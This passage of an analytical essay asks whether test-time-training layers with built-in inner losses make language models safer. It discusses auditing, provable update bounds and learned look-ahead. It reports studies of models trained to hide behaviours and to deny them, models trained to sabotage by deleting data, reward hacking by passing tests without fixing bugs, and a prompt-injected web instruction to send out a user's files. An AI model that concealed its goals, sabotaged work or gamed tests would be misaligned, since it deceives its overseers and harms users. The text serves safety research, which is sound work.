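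The recovered objective explained a mistake by the networks, which had learned to pair each item with the one after it. When von Oswald and colleagues gave them a list of questions and answers, the networks also treated each answer as a clue to the next, unrelated question. Their error rose before it fell, as did the error of ordinary least squares on the same pairs. An inspector would hope to make this sort of prediction from knowing an objective.

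All of this depended on artificial data for which least squares is a sensible method, and on researchers who already had a good idea of what to look for. Von Oswald and colleagues then built the objective into a layer, the original Mesa layer, which they later revised in MesaNet. They write that keys, values and queries now have a "precise, interpretable role".

The loss in a language model with TTT layers is written down, so an inspector doesn't have to work out the objective, a difficult step that the researchers faced in the artificial task. But the inspector must still find out what the keys and values mean, whereas the researchers already knew what every token meant. On natural text, interpreting the keys and values may well be harder than finding the objective.

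### Audits for hidden behaviour

Safety researchers usually want to know how the whole model behaves. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues tested how well auditors can uncover this. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary Transformer, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They then trained the models not to confess.

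The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When it had only a chat interface, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of attempts. The most useful tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied text openings for the audited model to continue. Tools for examining the network's internals generally helped less. They raised success on some of the models trained on documents describing their behaviour, but made little difference on models trained on conversations demonstrating it. Sparse autoencoders helped little on either kind.

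Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the audit. The agent sometimes used the tool too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a correct guess. The agent was a relatively small model, and a better auditor might have done more with the same tools. Still, the finding suggests that access to fast weights might not be enough for a successful audit.

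Access to the inner loss would help even less in such an audit, because training the same 14 behaviours into the slow weights of a network with TTT layers would leave every inner-loss formula unchanged. The fast weights might differ, but AuditBench contains no models that have them. A useful extension would be to hide behaviours in a Gated DeltaNet model and give only some auditors its fast weights.

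The test should include models without hidden behaviours. Anthropic did this in a blind audit of five models. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and two were benign. An auditor who searched thousands of memory matrices would probably find something odd in a few of them and, without such controls, could easily mistake it for evidence of a hidden behaviour.

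## Does a narrow loss in each layer limit what the whole network pursues?

A narrow inner loss does limit some things. In a network with key-value TTT layers, the inner loop changes only the fast weights, by a rule that anyone can read in the code or derive from it. The slow weights stay as they were at release, and the fast weights reset with each new text. If the network misbehaves, people can therefore rule out one cause, namely something the inner loop learned from an earlier user. (An agent that keeps notes in a file can still carry things over, but those notes are ordinary text.)

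The loss also depends only on quantities inside the model, so an inner step cannot favour a memory setting for its effects on the world. These limits are weaker for layers that train on next-token prediction, because their updates change ordinary feed-forward layers.

### Bounds on what an update can do

Because the update rule is known, engineers can calculate how large a memory could become. Take the delta rule with keys of length one, a step size β between 0 and 1, and values no longer than V. Let S be the size of the memory, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each write replaces the memory's answer to the key with a weighted average of the old answer and the new value, and leaves its answers to keys at right angles unchanged. It follows that:

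S_t² ≤ S_(t-1)² + βV²

A memory that starts empty therefore has a size of at most 100V after 10,000 tokens. With linear attention and a step size of 1, the limit is 10,000V, which the memory reaches if every token has the same key and the same value of length V. If fading leaves 90% of the memory's contents before each delta-rule write, its size never exceeds about 2.3V, however long the text is.

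This kind of bound can rule out a memory that grows out of control, but it does little to constrain the network's behaviour. Suppose a later layer refuses a request when the first entry of the memory's output is positive and complies when it is negative. The outputs (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) have the same length but lead to opposite behaviour. To limit what the network does, a proof has to account for how the remaining layers use the memory's output.

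Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do this for ordinary models that people update after release. They look for a lower and an upper limit for each weight such that every model within those limits meets a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on a given task. After each update, a program moves any weight outside its limits back to the nearest one. The updated model is then guaranteed to meet the requirement, regardless of the data or training method used.

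To check a box, they pass ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 1 and 2 and its input is 3, the product lies between 3 and 6, and the next layer calculates with that range. A second procedure enlarges the box as far as the requirement allows. The requirement concerns average performance on a kind of data. They estimate this average from a sample, so the guarantee includes a margin for sampling error and holds with a chosen probability.

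This method is difficult to apply to a TTT layer, even though a program could move the fast weights back into a box after every inner step. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues treat the weights and the test inputs as separate, whereas a TTT layer's fast weights come from the same text that contains the user's request. Suppose a network reads a request and later answers from its memory alone. A harmful request sets the memory to 1, a harmless one sets it to −1, and the network refuses when the memory is positive. This network behaves correctly, but any box that allows both values contains −1, where the network would comply, so the method cannot certify that it refuses harmful requests. A box with only positive numbers would pass, but keeping the memory inside it would make the network refuse every request. A useful proof would have to show which texts lead to which fast weights.

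Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also report that their bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider. The range calculation treats parts of a layer as independent even when they are not, and the resulting errors accumulate. For example, if two parts of a layer return the same weight between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the calculation gives a range of −1 to 1. In their language experiments, they updated only a linear layer on top of frozen embeddings, whereas Qwen3.8 has about 145 million fast weights in layers throughout the network. The method also assumes activation functions that never fall as their input rises. The activation function in TTT-MLP's memory falls slightly before it rises, though Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention ways to relax this assumption.

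A tight box can also prevent learning. In one test on handwritten digits, a model confined to its box reached only 20% accuracy on the next pair of digits. Accuracy rose to 73% when Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used some data from the new task to decide which weights to leave free. A TTT layer has no such data from the next user's text in advance.

Better bounds would still be useful because training at test time may weaken a model's safety training. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found this effect in ordinary language models, but they did not study networks with TTT layers.

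### From one layer to the whole network

Even a perfect bound on every memory would not determine what the rest of the network does with the contents. Two networks could be identical up to and including their last TTT layer. When the user asks the model to stop, the last memory returns 1 in both. The next layer multiplies this by 1 in one network, which stops, and by −1 in the other, which carries on. While the two networks read the same text, they have the same keys, values, inner losses and fast weights. Nobody could tell them apart by inspecting the inner loops, because they differ only in one slow weight after the last memory.

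This is why it matters that Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as a whole network that runs an optimization, not a subsystem inside it. They also define a system's behavioural objective as, roughly, the goal an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. The two networks above have identical inner losses but opposite behavioural objectives about stopping.

Nothing in training limits the combined layers to a narrow goal. The outer loop adjusts all the layers together to predict the next token, and later reinforcement learning may adjust them to earn a reward, such as for completing a programming task. This changes the projections so that the memories store whatever helps. For a programming agent, that could be the location of a bug, or a way to pass the tests without fixing the bug. The code defining the inner loss would be the same in both cases.

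The memories in a MesaNet all use the same formula, but training gives them different fitting problems. In almost every layer of a trained MesaNet, von Oswald and colleagues found one or two memories whose fitting problem became harder as the text went on, while the problem stayed about equally easy for the others. The researchers see a link to mesa-optimization, since the outer loop discovers the inner objectives, though not the optimizers.

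A network can solve a problem internally and then output a different answer, as happens in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine with a neural network that suggests moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, showed that in some difficult positions this network represents its own future moves and relies on them when choosing the next one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen after each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer preferred the winning move but the final output was a different one.

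The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. In 97% of them, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. Someone who had found the look-ahead and confirmed that it worked would still have predicted the wrong moves. Knowing the inner loss helps even less in predicting the output, because look-ahead at least concerns which move to play.

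### Goals that come from the prompt

Some of a language model's goals come from the text it reads. Suppose a memory is empty and the key (1, 0) stands for what the user wants done. The instruction "summarise the accounts" has the value (0.6, 0.8), and "falsify the accounts" has the value (0.8, 0.6). Both values have length one, so if one step halves the error, the squared-error loss falls from 1 to 0.25 in both cases. The memory later returns (0.3, 0.4) for the harmless instruction and (0.4, 0.3) for the harmful one.

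A monitor that recorded only the loss would show the same numbers for both instructions. The returned vectors differ, but the slow weights determine whether the model then obeys, refuses or asks a question. Real values can differ in length, so real losses would usually differ too. Even so, the formula does not make a harmful instruction harder to store, and a better memory retains both harmful and harmless instructions more accurately.

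The memory stores instructions from other sources by the same rule as the user's own requests, including a sentence on a web page such as "send the user's files to this address". Training may have led the projections to mark where a sentence came from, but the inner loss does not require this.

Whether a request is harmful sometimes depends on facts outside the text. "Delete the old backups" is a routine request from a computer's owner but sabotage from someone who has stolen the password. If the two prompts are word for word the same, every fast weight will also be the same.

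Resetting the fast weights when the text ends erases any instruction or goal stored only there, but a long session gives an agent plenty of time to act on it first.

### The comparison with linear attention

Ordinary linear attention offers a simple check on the idea that an explicit loss makes a layer safer. Its update is a gradient step on the dot-product loss, and von Oswald and colleagues show that this remains true when the memory fades. They add a penalty on large weights:

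ℓ(W) = −v · (Wk) + ((1 − γ)/2β) ||W||²

Here ||W||² is the sum of the squared entries of W. The gradient is −vkᵀ + ((1 − γ)/β)W. Subtracting β times this from W gives:

W_t = γW_(t-1) + βvkᵀ

This is linear attention with a forget factor γ. The first term of the loss is the energy function of Hopfield networks, a classic model of associative memory. Several other recurrent layers, including Mamba 2, have nearly the same update, so the same kind of loss describes them too.

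A layer is not safer just because its update can be described as a gradient step on a loss. The description also fits any layers that people trained before anyone noticed the loss. A programmer could take an existing model and replace the line that adds vkᵀ with a loss function and a call to compute its gradient, and the model's outputs would not change. Any safety advantage of a TTT layer therefore has to come from something other than the description. The argument extends to many TTT layers with nonlinear memories, which Liu and colleagues rewrote as a broader form of linear attention.

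Designers write the update formula of every standard layer, including linear attention. In an older recurrent layer, for instance, the new state is a fixed function of the old state and the new token, each multiplied by a matrix, and training only sets the values in the matrices. If a designer-written formula makes linear attention safer than a layer whose update comes from training, it is hard to name a standard layer that isn't safer in the same way.

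Writing out the loss lets a designer change the inner objective by editing one line and training a new network, without deriving the new update by hand. This helps the people who build the network but does not restrict the resulting network. The comparison does not, however, show that TTT layers are dangerous.

### Constraining the targets

A defender of built-in losses can reply that the loss is only half of the design, and that building it in helps when designers also control its targets. Hubinger and colleagues similarly suggest that designers specify the objective directly. The usual TTT layer does not follow this suggestion, because training shapes its targets.

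Suppose designers allow only four targets in one memory, which are fixed vectors for "summarise", "translate", "delete" and "send". A separate program, which the outer loop cannot change, chooses the target for each instruction. People could then read what this memory holds, and a filter could block every write of "delete". With the squared-error loss, repeated writes would also bring a disturbed memory back to its assigned vector, which linear attention does not do. So the comparison with linear attention does not refute this version of the argument.

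The separate program also has to recognise deletion requests however the user phrases them. This probably requires a trained classifier, which may fail on unfamiliar requests for the reason Hubinger and colleagues give about learned objectives. If the outer loop trains the part that chooses the targets, the network could learn to use the vector for "translate" to store deletion requests if this helped its predictions. The label would then mislead anyone who read the memory.

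Information can also bypass the memory. In Qwen3.8, for example, the attention layers would still hold the instruction even if it were blocked from being written to the memory. To limit the whole network this way, designers would have to constrain every route that information can take, and the model would probably become much less useful. Constrained targets seem more promising for a small component with one job, such as a memory that stores only a user's permissions.

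### Does a built-in optimizer displace a learned one?

TTT layers could still make a network safer indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that built-in optimization might reduce the need for learned optimization. If they were right, a TTT layer might make a dangerous mesa-optimizer less likely to develop elsewhere in the network.

An experiment from the 2023 study by von Oswald and colleagues comes close to testing this. Ordinary Transformers had learned to use several layers to fit a linear model to artificial sequences. A single Mesa layer, which has the solver built in, was slightly more accurate than six layers of linear attention. A network with one attention layer and one Mesa layer also did better than a seven-layer Transformer on all three families of tasks. So a built-in optimizer can replace several layers of learned optimization when both would do the same job.

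Training still had to define the solver's problem. In the two-layer network, the attention layer had to learn to pair neighbouring items, and these pairs were the solver's examples. The experiment also leaves the safety question open, because a two-layer network has little room for a second optimizer. A deeper network might optimize something else with the layers that the solver freed.

Learned optimization also does not appear in every network. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that one layer of linear attention learns to take a gradient step on a least-squares loss when the data meet a certain condition, but in general the trained layer does not learn plain gradient descent. A test of displacement therefore has to start with a task on which the network learns an optimizer when none is built in.

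Leela has Monte Carlo tree search built in, which was the example in the 2019 prediction, but its network learned to look ahead anyway. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several lines of play.

Leela's built-in search did not eliminate learned look-ahead, but the prediction was only that there might be less of it, so this does not refute the prediction. The way Leela trains may even encourage look-ahead. Leela uses the search to play its training games, and the network learns to predict how often the search visited each move. A network that looks ahead can predict this better. The search also runs outside the network, unlike a TTT layer's optimizer. A fair test would need a matching network that never trained on search results.

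A more decisive experiment could use MesaNet, because researchers can vary the strength of its built-in optimizer by changing the number of solver steps. They could train networks of the same size on the same data with 0, 5 and 30 steps. Even the 0-step version has a dot-product loss, so using 0 steps would weaken the built-in optimization without removing it. One set of networks would learn linear sequences, a task that relies mostly on the solver, and another would learn to solve mazes that require planning.

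The researchers would then look for learned optimization in the other layers, using methods like those of Jenner and colleagues. In the chess network, Jenner and colleagues replaced the information stored on one square with information from a slightly altered position. For the square of the move two turns ahead, the effect was large enough to lower the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other, less relevant squares would have lowered it only to about 37%. They also trained a probe that identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The proposed experiment should compare networks that solve the mazes equally well, since a better network might look ahead more for reasons unrelated to the solver. The training mazes could all have red doors and the test mazes blue ones, to test whether the solver also changes which goal the network learns.

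If look-ahead in the mazes weakened as the number of solver steps rose, the 2019 prediction would hold for this kind of layer, and TTT layers would have an indirect safety benefit. If look-ahead grew stronger, the better memory would probably be helping the network plan. It seems more likely that the solver would displace learned optimization on the linear sequences and make little difference in the mazes, because fitting values to keys does not involve comparing possible routes.
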